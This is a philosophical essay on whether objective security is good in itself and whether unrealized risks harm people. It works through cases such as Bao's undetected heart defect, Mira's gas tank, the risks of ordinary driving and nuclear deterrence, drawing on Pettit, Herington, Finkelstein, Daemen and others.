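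This reply also has a weakness, because comparing the villages means judging how much would need to change before the protection failed. Yang's objection to closeness accounts was that we can hardly judge this without some idea of what is likely. The comparison is easy here because the numbers are so different, but it would be much harder to say whether fifty reluctant conspirators are a more remote possibility than five eager ones.

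Goodin and Jackson's alternative avoids these problems because a person's chance of being attacked can be low without being zero. On this view, the chance of a violent attack under the rule of law is so low that we should ignore it when assessing how free people are. But it would be rash to ignore it when assessing how secure a population is, because tiny individual risks can add up to many deaths.

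In his version of the objection, Gerald Gaus imagines a general with a missile he could launch at any time. Gaus accepts that everyone else is less secure than if the general had no missile, but he finds it absurd to say that the missile makes them all less free. A critic of robust freedom can therefore accept that a mere power to attack reduces security. Gaus's example doesn't settle whether the power does so by raising the chance of an attack or by making people's safety less robust.

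### From a robust good to a right

Some of what Pettit says about law supports Shue's argument. On Pettit's theory, the voters had the thin good of casting a vote without interference on the day the gang's van broke down, but they lacked the rich good of freedom to vote.

Pettit holds that laws make good behavior more likely and reassure everyone that people will behave well. He thinks laws also create robust goods that nobody could have without laws.

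A criminal trial shows how someone might derive a right from a robust good. Suppose a judge acquits an innocent woman because he likes her face. She receives the thin good of escaping an undeserved punishment, but only by his favour, since he would have convicted her if she had been plain or had reminded him of someone he disliked. If other people owe her respect, and respect requires that her liberty not depend on anyone's favour, then she can demand a proper procedure even if the verdict would be the same without it.

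This argument depends on the demand for respect. Friendship is a robust good too, but nobody has a right to a particular person's friendship. To get from a robust good to a right, we must add that everyone owes the good to everyone else, which is plausible for respect but not for love. The idea of robustness gives a sceptic no reason to accept that people owe each other any such good.

Pettit is a consequentialist, who holds that we should ultimately judge what is right by how much good it does. He therefore allows that respect could give way in an extreme case, for example if only disrespectful acts could preserve life on earth. On his view, the value of being robustly secure gives governments a weighty reason to protect each person, but leaving someone exposed is not always prohibited.

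### Disease, accidents and other people

The definition of robust security covers more than threats from other people. Carol's heart would have kept beating if she had run for a bus or caught influenza, while Bao's might not have. We can therefore truthfully say that Carol had her health more robustly than Bao.

Pettit's reason for valuing robustness concerns harms that depend on someone's free choice. For harms with natural causes, he says, we care about probability. A heart defect doesn't depend on anyone's choice, so on this view Bao had good reason to want better odds, but no further reason to want her health to be robust.

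Pettit suggests that someone whose cruelty is a pathology, and who therefore lacks free will, is a source of harm more like a force of nature than like other people. Strangely, this implies that if two neighbours are equally likely to attack you, one deranged and the other merely bad-tempered, only the bad-tempered one gives you a reason to want more than good odds of safety. Pettit could answer that you can demand restraint only from someone capable of it, but that explains why you would have a complaint against the bad-tempered neighbour, not why you are less secure beside him.

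Accidents often involve both chance and other people's choices. A fire may start by chance, but other people decide whether the fire brigade has working engines. If the council neglects the engines because it despises a poor district, the residents depend on its goodwill much as the worker depended on his employer's. They would not depend on it in this way if the engines failed because of an undetectable crack in a pipe, even though their homes would burn just as quickly.

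Herington argues that the same limit prevents Pettit's work from supporting a general defence of objective security. Only a few goods are robust in Pettit's sense, and each needs to be robust only against certain changes. For you to enjoy someone's love, her care must be able to survive changes in her attitude to you, but not every change that might deprive you of it. Herington accepts that security of some goods in some respects may therefore be part of a good life, but he denies that this shows anything about security as such.

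He also considers whether Bao's defect made her friendships worse, since her friends' care would not last through all her possible futures. In many of them she was dead by thirty-five. But Pettit's priming limit excludes these futures, because the dead do not need care. Her friends would have cared for her in every future in which she was alive, so they were as good friends to her as Carol's were to Carol. If Bao's life lacked something that Carol's had, it was not in how other people were disposed to treat her.

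## Does security nobody notices make a life better?

Many people still think that Carol had a better life than Bao. Step 2 of the argument is that objective security is good in itself or as a necessary part of what is good. To support it, defenders have to show that Carol's life was better, and that people are not merely reacting to how bad Bao's odds were at thirty.

### Two finished lives

The intuition does not depend on the details of Bao's story. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* (Koplin, Gyngell and Savulescu, 2019) discusses two worlds that are identical except that one is exposed to meteors without its inhabitants knowing. Many people would prefer to live in the unexposed world, even if no meteor ever arrived.

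Such cases are hard to judge because we know the odds. People choosing between Bao's life and Carol's naturally imagine themselves at the start, when Carol's is obviously the better bet. They may still dread a 30 percent risk of death even after being told that both women will live for exactly ten more years.

The odds are easier to ignore if we ask which past someone should hope to have had. Suppose a woman wakes up in hospital with no memory of the past ten years. Her doctors say that she is either Bao or Carol, and that if she is Bao, the defect has since healed. She may shudder at the thought that she was Bao, but it is not obvious that she should hope she was Carol in the way she would hope that those years were happy rather than miserable.

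People will probably answer this question differently, so defenders of objective security need an argument as well as an intuition. Herington looks for that argument in the main theories of well-being. Hedonism, the view that only pleasure and suffering count, doesn't provide it, because Bao's decade felt just like Carol's. Two other theories look more promising. One holds that a life goes well if the person gets what she wants, and the other that it goes well if she exercises the capacities that make her human.

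### The argument from desire

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposure to a risk sets back "a person's most fundamental interests". People prefer a low chance of harm to a high one. If frustrated desires make a person's life worse, then a risk makes her worse off in one respect, whether or not the harm occurs.

Rowe notes that this claim covers only *welfare interests*, such as health and freedom from coercion, which people need to pursue any goal. So it applies to Bao's heart but not to interests in particular goals, such as a politician's interest in winning an election.

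The argument does not depend on what Bao feels or knows. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes the claim that risk itself makes someone worse off from the claim that it does so through its effects, such as anxiety. Finkelstein makes the first claim. On her view, Bao wanted to be free of mortal danger at every moment for ten years, and she was never free of it in that time.

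Herington replies that the answer depends on which desires count. The theory of well-being is implausible if it counts all of a person's actual desires. If it counts only her fully informed desires, he thinks the desire to be free of an unrealized risk would not be among them.

### Desires that come true unnoticed

He has two objections to counting actual desires. In the first, a person wants to drink what is in a glass because she thinks it is a delicious chardonnay, when it is really an awful sherry. Drinking it would satisfy her desire but hardly benefit her.

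A defender can answer that only desires for things people want for their own sake should count. The drinker wants the liquid only as a means to a pleasant drink. But people may also want a low risk of death only as a means to staying alive. If so, this answer also excludes the desire that Finkelstein relies on, and Bao's defect frustrated no desire that counts.

Herington's second objection concerns desires that are satisfied without the person knowing. A man on the subway sees an attractive stranger and, though he isn't looking for romance, wants the stranger to find him attractive. The stranger does, but both hide their attraction, get off at different stops and never learn that it was mutual. Herington finds it implausible that this satisfied desire made the man better off.

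The example works partly because the desire is so slight. Suppose instead that a woman's husband has a long affair, which she never discovers and which never changes how he treats her. She wants a faithful husband and doesn't have one. Many people think this is bad for her, and if they are right, events can make a person's life worse without the person ever noticing.

The affair still differs from an unrealized risk, because the wife lacked what she wanted, her husband's fidelity, whereas Bao wanted to go on living and did. Bao's case is more like that of a wife whose husband might have met someone at a conference and had an affair if bad weather hadn't cancelled the conference. If we think this wife was unlucky too, it is probably because of what we learn about her husband, and we learn nothing similar from a heart defect.

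One way to avoid the conclusion that people can benefit without noticing is to count a desire as satisfied if the person believes it has come true. On this view, Bao was as well off as Carol, and only belief security matters. But the deceived wife would then be as well off as a wife whose husband is faithful.

Herington mentions another option, on which a satisfied desire benefits someone only if she believes it has been satisfied. He does not test his objections against this option. The options give different results for the desire to be free of a deadly heart defect.

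| The desire counts as satisfied if | Ava | Bao | Carol | Dina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it has come true | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| she believes it has | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| both | No | No | Yes | No |

Requiring both seems the most plausible of the three. It implies that the man on the subway gained nothing and that the deceived wife missed something. It also favours Carol over Bao, because Carol was healthy and knew it. Herington's subway example is therefore no objection to this version of Finkelstein's argument.

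Even so, the argument works only if people want to be free of risk for its own sake, and it makes the value of security depend on what they want. A climber may want his climbs to be truly dangerous. If somebody secretly fixes the loose rock on his favourite route, the argument implies that the extra security makes his life worse.

### What an informed Bao would want

The alternative is to count only the desires a person would have if she were fully rational and fully informed. An informed drinker would not want the sherry. But an informed Bao would know that her defect was never going to affect her, and Herington sees little reason for her to want to be free of it.

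The philosopher Stephen Perry made a similar objection. According to *Lex Loci 2013*, a student law journal, Finkelstein answers that Perry's point matters only if the law should compensate people only for bad outcomes.

This answer has some merit. Even if the deceived wife's fully informed self knew that the affair would never come to light or affect her, she would presumably still want a faithful husband. Learning that something will have no effects removes a person's desire to avoid it only if she wanted to avoid it because of its effects. So whether an informed Bao would mind her defect again depends on whether she wanted security for its own sake.

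It is also unclear how much an informed Bao could know. Herington treats the future as open, so on Bao's thirtieth birthday there may have been no fact about whether her heart would fail. Even someone who knew every fact that day would know only that she had a 2.8 percent chance of reaching forty, and would want the defect gone. Herington can consistently reply that he is judging Bao's life after it has ended, when the outcome is settled, but this limits his objection to *ex post* judgments.

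Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Security and Distribution, or Should You Care about Merely Possible Losses?*, says the burden is on Finkelstein's side to explain why an informed person would value objective security, and this seems fair. He thinks it would be odd to want security against possible events that never happen and that one never hears about. It may be odd, but some people probably do want it. Finkelstein's argument could show that objective security is good for them, but not that it is good for everyone.

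### The argument from planning

John (2011), in *Security, Knowledge and Well-being*, asks whether being at risk of not meeting one's physical needs in the future is part of how well one's life is going now. His argument that it is does not depend on what anyone wants. Herington sets it out roughly as follows:

1. A person who lacks the capacity to make reasonable plans is worse off for it.
2. A person lacks that capacity if she cannot reasonably presuppose that she will go on meeting her vital needs.
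3. A person who lacks objective security in her vital needs cannot reasonably presuppose this.
4. So a person who lacks objective security in her vital needs is worse off for it.

John takes his account of planning from the philosopher Michael Bratman. On this account, a plan is a commitment to an end, and the planner can leave most of the steps for later. A teacher can plan to grade exams this afternoon without deciding which to read first. But her plan has to be coherent. If she thinks she must fetch the exams from her office, she has to intend to fetch them, and on Herington's reading she must also believe that she can.

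A coherent plan is *rational*. John adds that a plan is *reasonable* only if the beliefs it presupposes are likely to be true. If the exams burned in a fire last night and the teacher hasn't heard, her plan is rational but not reasonable. Almost every plan presupposes that the planner will be alive to carry it out, so a serious risk of death threatens nearly all of a person's plans at once.

The first premise is attractive because a person who cannot plan can hardly build a career or raise a family, and many philosophers think such projects are part of a good life.

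The second premise is doubtful, because plans can be conditional. Daemen gives the example of someone who plans to start a family if she finds a caring partner. She doesn't have to believe she will find one, as long as she doesn't believe she won't. Similarly, Ava could start a medical degree and plan to finish it if she lives.

Daemen uses this example against Herington's view that planning requires belief security, but it counts equally against John. Ava can still plan, but she lacks a good reason to begin long projects. Training for five years makes little sense for someone with a 17 percent chance of living that long.

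The third premise is too strong. At any time during the decade, Bao had a 70 percent chance of surviving another year and a 49 percent chance of surviving another two. If "likely" means more likely than not, she could reasonably presuppose her survival in any plan that took less than about 23 months, so the defect made only her longer plans unreasonable.

### Dina's unused security

Herington's main objection uses Dina, the woman with a sound heart who is convinced that she has Ava's defect. In this version, she and Ava both make only short, sketchy plans. They have some happy moments but achieve little, and they die at the same age after outwardly identical lives. John's view implies that Dina is better off than Ava, because she would be warranted in believing that she will survive. Herington disagrees, because people have to plan with the beliefs they have, and a warrant for a belief that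 Dina doesn't hold is no use to her.

John could reply that Dina had the capacity to make reasonable plans but never used it, like a strong swimmer who is too frightened to enter the water. He values the capacity, not the plans. But we usually value such capacities because people can use them, and Dina could not use hers until she changed her belief about her heart.

Even if Herington is right about Dina, her case shows only that objective security is not enough for the good of planning. That is compatible with John's conclusion, which requires only that objective security be necessary. To refute John, Herington needs someone, perhaps Bao, who lacked objective security and still had everything that is valuable about planning.

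Herington considers three reasons why planning might be good for people apart from its results:

- A person who plans understands what she is doing and what kind of person she is.
- Planning is part of achieving something, as opposed to merely getting it.
- Plans connect a person's earlier and later selves, so that she governs her life as a whole.

None of these benefits of planning seems to require that the planner's assumptions are likely to be true. Bao knew what she intended, she could pursue difficult aims, and her plans linked one year of her life to the next. Herington concludes that planning has this value if it is rational, and that rational planning requires belief security but not objective security.

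### Plans that rest on a mistake

Suppose Bao spent nine years founding a school and opened it shortly before she died. On her thirtieth birthday, her chance of living that long was about 4 percent. We might wonder whether she really achieved it or was just very lucky.

She was lucky to live long enough to build the school, but she did not build it by luck. Similarly, a mountaineer who crosses a snow bridge that could have collapsed at any moment has still climbed the mountain by her own skill. Luck diminishes an achievement when the success results from luck instead of skill, as when a gust of wind carries a bad archer's arrow to the target.

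Some mistakes do spoil an achievement. If a historian spends nine years on a biography that relies on forged private diaries, she has not written the book she set out to write, even if nobody finds out. But Bao built exactly the school she set out to build. Her plan presupposed that she would live to open it, and she did. She was wrong about the condition of her heart, so she was right about her survival only by luck.

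This makes Bao more like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock than like a house on rotten foundations. The person reading the clock catches her train, but she doesn't know the time. Many philosophers count knowledge among the things that are good for people. Carol knew that she could expect to live and Bao did not, so perhaps knowledge is the good that Bao's life lacked.

But Ava had knowledge too, since she knew that her heart was defective. If Bao missed something by being wrong about her heart, an accurate medical report would have supplied it without making her any safer. Dina was also wrong about her heart, although she was in no danger. The knowledge argument therefore supports the value of being right. It supports the value of being secure only if knowing that one is safe is better than knowing that one is in danger, apart from how each feels.

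### What security does for a flourishing life

Daemen comes close to making that further claim. She understands well-being as human flourishing, which includes things that are good for people whatever they feel or want. For example, a life with a real friend is better than one with an imaginary friend, even if both feel the same. She asks what each sense of security adds to a flourishing life.

Daemen argues that objective security mostly does not make a life better. Suppose a woman is certain to keep her house next year. She will benefit from having the house then, but her certain prospect of having it does her no good now. Daemen adds that objective security is usually the kind we care about most, because it means we will have good things later.

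Belief security helps in a different way, by saving people time, energy and money. Daemen takes this point from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, whose book *Disadvantage* (2007) examines what it is to be badly off. They observe that people are at a disadvantage if their *functionings*, the things they manage to do and be, are insecure. Someone who fears an attack in the street may take taxis everywhere, or stay at home and miss many opportunities, even if nobody ever attacks her.

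The burden of taking precautions is an important way in which unrealized risks make people's lives worse, but it depends on what people believe. A woman who wrongly thinks her street is dangerous pays the same taxi fares as a woman who is right, while a woman unaware of a real danger pays none. Bao took no precautions against heart failure, so her defect didn't make her life worse in this way.

Daemen argues that belief security brings its full benefit only if the belief is accurate. A man who is sure that he will always be healthy may save money by not buying health insurance, but then be unable to afford treatment when he falls ill. She admits that a false belief can sometimes leave him better off. If he saves $30,000 in premiums over ten years and then needs treatment that costs $20,000, he is $10,000 better off. But he would have gained more if he had stayed well. Bao stayed well, so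 she got as much of this benefit as Carol did.

Felt security helps people sleep, concentrate and relax. Wolff and de-Shalit note that stress and anxiety can damage people's health and their ability to play and plan. It is harder to say whether being unafraid is good when the danger is real. If a thief is about to steal your wallet, fear will spoil the minutes beforehand, but it may also help you run or scream in time.

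Herington thinks it is best to have accurate beliefs about danger without fear, because fear interferes with clear thinking. Daemen leans towards Aristotle's view that people should feel fear at the right times. Bao was calm when, on Aristotle's view, fear would have been appropriate.

Daemen suggests that believing you are secure, and feeling secure, are worth more in themselves when you really are secure, just as a friendship is worth more when it is mutual than when it only seems so. In her 2024 thesis, she made appropriate belief and an appropriate absence of fear part of the definition of security, and contrasted them with "blissful ignorance". She expected some readers to disagree about the value of being rightly at ease.

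Perhaps the best remaining case for objective security is that being rightly at ease is part of well-being. If it is, Carol had this good, but Bao and Dina did not, and neither did Ava, who was presumably afraid. Nobody can be rightly at ease about a danger unless she is really safe from it, so objective security would be a basic good in Herington's sense.

However, the comparison with friendship gives only limited support. A false friend withholds the affection that makes friendship worth having. Bao's ease fitted what actually happened to her heart, though it did not fit her odds. This mismatch made her life worse only if it matters that people's feelings fit the chances as well as the outcomes, and someone could reasonably care about that only a little.

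### Too much security

Daemen also argues that security can make a life worse. As a student, she loved sharing a house with twelve others and eating with them every night, but it would have been bad for her to be bound to go on living there after she graduated. Someone might object that she could always have moved out. Daemen replies that if she was going to leave, she was not bound to stay, though she could have been secure in the *option* of staying.

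Accurate belief can also reduce enjoyment. Getting into graduate school is less exciting for someone who already knew she would. Daemen cites the philosopher Charles Larmore, who thought that unexpected goods are part of what makes life worth living. Mountaineers enjoy some fear, and perhaps people about to declare their love do too. Overcoming difficulties may help people develop their abilities, so a life of complete certainty could leave them with little to achieve.

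Herington replies that enjoyable fear is usually brief and concerns small or simulated dangers, as in a horror film. People whose basic needs are constantly at risk do not find it exhilarating. He suspects that we can enjoy a moment of insecurity only if we feel secure in general.

Because of these drawbacks, more security is not always better. Security can still have value in itself, since friendship and knowledge have drawbacks too. Daemen concludes that the right amount probably differs from person to person. Hobbes, who said that he and fear were born twins, would have wanted more security than Nietzsche, who recommended living dangerously.

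### Herington's earlier view

Herington had been more sympathetic to objective security two years earlier. In a 2017 article on climate change, he argued that being at risk of losing basic goods lowers a person's well-being, even if she never knows of the risk or loses anything. He thought this gave governments an extra reason to provide insurance against climate damage. Mintz-Woo criticized the article in 2019.

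Part of the dispute was about evidence. Herington had cited a study by Anandi Mani and colleagues in which poor sugarcane farmers did worse on mental tests before their harvest than after it. He attributed this to the risk that the harvest would fail. Mintz-Woo points out that farmers can estimate the size of a sugarcane crop months ahead. Also, 316 of the farmers took the tests after the harvest but before the buyers paid them, and their results were similar to those of the whole sample. These farmers no longer risked a failed harvest but were still poor, so poverty rather than risk seems to have affected their thinking. In any case, such a study could provide little evidence about risks that people don't know about.

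For unknown risks, Herington had relied on *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He applied it to a single person's possible futures. In about 28 of every 1,000 futures possible for Bao at thirty, she lived to forty. If we care about how well-being is distributed across these futures, and especially about the worst of them, Bao's prospects were terrible, even though she did live to forty.

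Mintz-Woo replies that the argument doesn't need prioritarianism. Someone who wants the most total well-being would also rather give food or medicine to those who have least, because it does them the most good. His deeper worry is that protecting possible people, who far outnumber actual ones, uses up resources that actual people need. A family that buys insurance and never claims could have spent the premiums on something else. He finds it implausible that we should prefer to help the family's merely possible counterparts.

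The insurance example is not quite fair to Herington. Suppose that 1,000 farmers each have a 1 percent chance of losing a $50,000 crop this year. If each pays a premium of $500, the total is just enough to compensate the ten farmers expected to lose their crops, so the insurance helps actual people. A better test would be a town that pays for fire engines in a year without fires. Even there, Mintz-Woo's argument shows at most that unneeded protection is worth less than the other things the money could buy, and the protection could still be good for people.

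The argument from distribution has a more basic problem. Even if Bao's possible futures were badly distributed, this does not explain why the actual Bao was worse off. A lottery winner is no poorer because she would have lost in nearly all her other possible futures. The bad distribution is a reason to help Bao at thirty, when nobody knows which future will be hers, but it is hard to see how it could still count against her life once she has had one of the good futures.

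### Before the outcome, and risks from other people

By 2019 Herington had come to reject the claim that objective security is, in general, basically good for people. The case for rejecting it is fairly strong but narrower than it may appear, because it concerns only lives judged *ex post* and uses only risks from natural causes.

He accepts, citing Wolff and de-Shalit, that insecurity matters when we ask, before the outcome is known, who is worst off. Governments make nearly all their decisions about risk before they know the outcome, so his conclusion does not weaken their usual reasons to reduce risks.

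A defender might say that Bao was badly off at thirty-five even if her life as a whole was no worse than Carol's, since John asked about *current* well-being. But this would be strange. If each of Bao's ten years was worse than Carol's, we would expect the decade to be worse as well, since nothing later made up for the difference.

The argument covers only natural risks. Herington allows that the risks people impose on each other may wrong their victims, and the argument leaves open that these risks may also be bad for them. A woman whose neighbour is prepared to kill her seems to lack something that Bao had, even if the neighbour never does it and she never finds out.

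It would still be unclear whether she lacked security or only respect. A pair of cases can separate the two. Two neighbours each secretly decide to let chance settle whether they poison the woman next door. One will do it if a coin lands heads, and the other will do it if one particular ticket is drawn from a thousand. Neither woman is poisoned, and neither suspects anything. If only disrespect matters, the two women were about equally badly off. If security matters too, the first woman was much worse off, because her neighbour was 500 times as likely to poison her.

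## Is the loss of security a harm when nothing happens?

The man who tossed a coin to decide whether to poison his neighbour left her far less secure than the woman whose neighbour drew one ticket from a thousand. If objective security is part of well-being, or necessary for some part of it, both women lost something good. Whether their neighbours *harmed* them is a further question, because people can lack good things without having been harmed, as a man who was never handsome may lack good looks.

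### Worse off than she would have been

On the standard comparative account of harm, an event harms a person if she is worse off than she would have been without it. The version in *What it means for an event to harm* counts each respect separately, so an event harms someone *pro tanto* if she would have been better off in some respect without it. A surgeon who saves a patient by amputating her leg harms her in one respect but leaves her better off overall.

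Suppose a chemical company puts a tank of poisonous gas behind Mira's house on 1 January and takes it away on 31 December. There is a 1 percent chance that a leak will kill her during the year. The tank doesn't leak, and Mira never learns what was in it. Without the tank, she would have had the same job, friends and worries, but her job and friendships would have been more secure. If a year of that extra security was worth anything to her, the company harmed her in one respect, and it harmed her overall if the tank brought her no benefits.

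If security is a good in its own right, the argument that losing it is a harm even when nothing happens is hard to fault, and critics often attack the premise instead. Stephen Perry holds that only setbacks to core interests, such as life, health and dignity, are harms. He excludes the interest in not being at risk of injury because it derives from the interest in not being injured. But anyone who accepts the premise already accepts that the interest in security isn't merely derivative.

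It is harder to say how much security Mira lost, because her risk, like Bao's, may depend on which group we put her in. In her 2021 article, Maheshwari turns this into an objection. A passenger on a badly maintained plane may run a 50 percent risk as someone who flies in such planes and 5 percent as someone who flies on Thursdays. If she minds only the higher risk, the flight seems both to harm her and not to, whereas a stab in the leg hurts however we describe it. The defender can answer that the faulty engine is a fact about this plane, and that a figure that ignores it measures her danger poorly.

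### When does the harm occur?

By the following January, Mira has everything she would have had without the tank, so if she lost something, it is hard to say what it was.

Rowe presses this difficulty with an example. Beth builds a lottery machine that holds twenty numbered balls and fires a gun at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench, if ball 13 comes out. Another ball comes out, and Adam notices nothing. There is a risk only while the balls are tumbling, and Rowe denies that tumbling balls interfere with Adam's interests. Someone who knew all the causes could predict that ball 13 would stay in the machine. A guardian of Adam's interests who heard this prediction would pay nothing to stop the machine, just as she would pay nothing to remove an empty gun.

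Stefánsson replies that the objective chance of an event is the degree of belief an ideal reasoner would have in it if she were as well informed as possible. If a perfect prediction is possible, the chance of ball 13 was zero, and Adam was never at risk. If it isn't possible, the guardian may have good reason to pay. He compares such a chance to the temperature, which depends on facts outside anyone's mind and can make a run unsafe whether or not the runner knows it.

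This solves the problem of the predictor but brings back the determinist's worry. In a deterministic world, Stefánsson's view allows for unrealized risks only if there is some limit on what even an ideal reasoner could know.

A simpler answer in Mira's case is that if security is a good that people have *during* a period, she was harmed during the year of the tank, and the absence of harm in January is no objection. Suppose someone secretly locks a sleeping woman's bedroom door at midnight and unlocks it at six. When she wakes at seven, nothing is missing, but she was not free to leave between midnight and six. Anyone who thinks she lost some liberty accepts that a person can lose a good for a time and get all of it back. A sceptic may reasonably reply that the sleeper lost nothing worth having, but that is a doubt about whether such goods have value when nobody uses them, which we have agreed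 to set aside.

Both sides overstate what the guardian's willingness to pay proves. If she values Adam's life at £1 million, a 1 in 20 chance of his death already gives her reason to pay £50,000 to stop the machine. Security has a value of its own only if she should pay more than that.

### Counting the same loss twice

Suppose 100 people each run a 1 percent risk of a loss valued at 100, and exactly one of them will suffer it. The expected loss is 100 × 0.01 × 100 = 100, and the actual loss is also 100. If we also count each exposure as a harm of 1, the total rises to 200. The critic says this counts the same loss twice.

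Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, answers with an idea from Claire Finkelstein. When a risk leads to a broken leg, the harm of the risk becomes part of the harm of the broken leg, as a seed becomes part of the plant that grows from it. On this view, we should count the risk separately only when the injury never happens. This also avoids a regress in which someone who breaks a leg suffers the break, the risk of the break, the risk of that risk, and so on.

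Absorption works tolerably well for a single victim but barely reduces the total. The person who suffers the loss is no longer counted as losing an extra 1 for her exposure, but the other 99 still are, so the total falls only from 200 to 199. Absorption also has an odd effect when we compare this lottery with a policy that inflicts the whole loss on one known person.

| What we count | One person certain to lose 100 | 100 people at 1 percent, one of whom loses 100 |
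|---|---|---|
| The loss only | 100 | 100 |
| The loss and every exposure | 200 | 200 |
| The loss, with the victim's exposure absorbed | 100 | 199 |

With absorption, spreading a risk over 100 people is almost twice as bad as picking a victim in advance. Most people would say spreading the risk is fairer, and few would say it does twice the harm.

Defenders do better to question the value of 1 assigned to each exposure. That value is the expected loss, 1 percent of 100. It measures how bad each person's prospects were before the draw, so adding it to the loss after the draw mixes an *ex ante* measure with an *ex post* one. If security is a separate good, it needs a value of its own. At 0.1 for each exposure, the total would be 110, with nothing counted twice. Similarly, a theft can deprive the owner of a bicycle and also reduce the trust that everyone else in the street has in one another.

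It is hard to measure how much people value security itself, because what they spend on smoke alarms mostly reflects how much they want to avoid a fire. So someone who argues that losing security is a further harm can answer the objection that this counts the same harm twice without being able to say whether that harm is large or negligible.

Bowen makes a related objection about two people who suffer the same electric shock, one after running a 50 percent risk of it and the other a 25 percent risk. If risk is harmful, the first was harmed more, which seems wrong. But the example is persuasive partly because the danger is brief. If one of them had lived beside a dangerous cable for ten years and the other for an afternoon, it would not be strange to say that the first had also lost ten years of security, at least for someone who already values security.

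### Every driver on the road

Every driver slightly raises the chance that someone nearby will die. If that is a harm, a careful woman driving to the library harms everyone she passes. Maheshwari objects that this view stretches the concept of harm too far and trivializes it, since we normally think we have strong reasons, and often a duty, not to harm people.

The obvious reply is that small risks do small harms. If a passing car has a one in a billion chance of killing a pedestrian, it would take ten million passing cars to equal the risk from Mira's tank. We already say that one car's exhaust does almost no damage to anybody's lungs, while traffic on a busy road outside a school does a good deal. Even under John Stuart Mill's principle that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, harm is necessary but never sufficient to justify interference.

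This reply is incompatible with some accounts of risk. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that a risk harms people by taking away safe options, much as a hidden trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely. On this view, the trap takes away that option if it could hurt someone, however unlikely that is. Maheshwari points out that a trap that works one time in two would then do no more harm than one that works one time in 200. If so, the careful driver would harm pedestrians as much as the drunk one. Accounts that measure security by how likely harm is avoid this result.

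Saying that a risk takes away security only if it exceeds some threshold does not help avoid the problem. If the threshold were a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, 100,000 cars could pass a woman's door without affecting her security, and the next car would take it all away. Shue's limit to standard threats does not help either, because it restricts what people can demand from society and does not define what harms them.

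We also can't excuse the driver by pointing out that everyone benefits from roads. On the comparative account, harm depends on what would have happened without *this* trip, and the pedestrians would have had the roads anyway. We have to accept that ordinary driving does a huge number of tiny harms, most of them easily justified. That sounds odd, but it seems to be mostly because the word "harm" suggests something serious.

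### Threatening someone who is already in danger

A harder case for the comparative account concerns a woman with two enemies. One wires a bomb to her car that has a 90 percent chance of killing her this week. The other then poisons her medicine, with an independent 90 percent chance of killing her. By luck, both attempts fail. The bomb reduced her chance of survival from 100 to 10 percent and the poison reduced it from 10 to 1 percent, so the bomber took 90 percentage points of security from her and the poisoner took only nine. If the order were reversed, the poisoner would be the worse offender, although neither would have done anything different. Yet what the poisoner did seems no better than what the bomber did.

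We can remove the difference by measuring losses in proportion to what the victim had. Each enemy then took nine-tenths of her remaining chance. But if the second enemy wires another bomb to the same switch, so that it will explode exactly when the first one does, he takes nothing from her on either measure.

The comparative account has the same trouble with completed murders. If two assassins shoot a man at the same instant and either bullet would have killed him, neither assassin made him worse off than he would otherwise have been. Anyone who accepts the account already needs an answer to this, perhaps that the two assassins harmed him together. The same answer will cover the two bombers, so their case gives no special reason to deny that security is something people can lose.

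Placani's own explanation is that someone who deliberately raises the chance of harm to an unconsenting person, with the aim of harming her, denies her equal standing and sets back her interest in dignity. In one of her examples, a daughter takes aim at her mother from a distance, but a car blocks her view and she never fires. Placani holds that the mother is worse off because her daughter has made her a target. On this account, both bombers harm the woman, but the driver on her way to the library harms nobody because she isn't aiming to harm anyone.

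Rowe responds by imagining a woman who pulls the trigger of a revolver that she believes contains one live round, when she has actually loaded a blank. She shows her victim the same contempt, but he is in no danger of being shot. Placani requires a real increase in the likelihood of harm, but her explanation, that being someone's target is harmful, applies equally to the case of the blank. So the insult to dignity and the loss of security seem to be different injuries, and either can occur without the other. Mira lost security without this kind of insult, since the company wasn't trying to kill her.

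This separation helps with the two bombers. We may think they behaved equally badly because they did equal *wrong*, even if one took much less from her. In *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, Maheshwari (2024) develops the idea that what makes it wrong to risk an outcome is connected with what would make it wrong to cause it. If that is right, we can condemn a risk without first deciding whether it did any harm.

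### Creating a danger and discovering one

Suppose a survey finds an abandoned mine under a town. The discovery lowers house prices and keeps people awake at night, but it doesn't reduce their objective security, because the mine was already there. If the council then fills the mine, the survey will have made them more secure.

People easily confuse a rise in danger with the discovery of danger, because discovery raises the *estimate* of the danger. A doctor who sees Bao's true scan will raise her estimate of the chance that Bao dies this year from almost nothing to 30 percent, but Bao's heart stays the same. The clinic that sent Bao the wrong report didn't create her danger either. Its mistake reduced her security if she could have had treatment, but otherwise it only spared her the fear that Ava felt.

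Bao's heart defect is an awkward test of step 4 because she was born with it. We can still say that she was worse off than she would have been with a healthy heart. But *Harm and risks of harm* (2022), a Cambridge doctoral thesis that defends the view that unwanted risks are harms, holds that a person suffers harm only if she is worse off than she was before. Bao never had a healthy heart, so on that account the defect never harmed her, even if it deprived her of something good. A better test would be a heart infection that she caught at thirty-five and recovered from at thirty-six without ever noticing it.

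Councils and clinics can also do harm by leaving a danger alone. If the council learns of the mine and does nothing, the residents are less secure than they would have been if it had acted. On the comparative account, this loss is as large as the one caused by digging a new mine. Anyone who thinks digging the mine is worse needs a further principle to distinguish creating a danger from failing to remove it.

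### Hostages who live ordinary lives

Nuclear deterrence is a clear large-scale example of people living under a danger that others created and that has not struck. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each discouraged the other from attacking by threatening retaliation that would have killed millions of civilians. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. People in the threatened cities continued to work, marry and save for retirement.

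The theologian Paul Ramsey compared nuclear deterrence to tying babies to the bumpers of cars to make drivers careful. It might prevent accidents, but it would be a terrible thing to do to the babies. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer agreed that the threatened civilians were hostages, but he thought the comparison misleading because deterrence does not injure or confine them, and they can live as they please. He therefore held that we cannot condemn deterrence for anything it does to its hostages. He thought the wrong lay in the threat itself, a readiness to commit mass murder. He nonetheless defended deterrence, with evident discomfort, as a response to a permanent emergency for which there might be no practical alternative.

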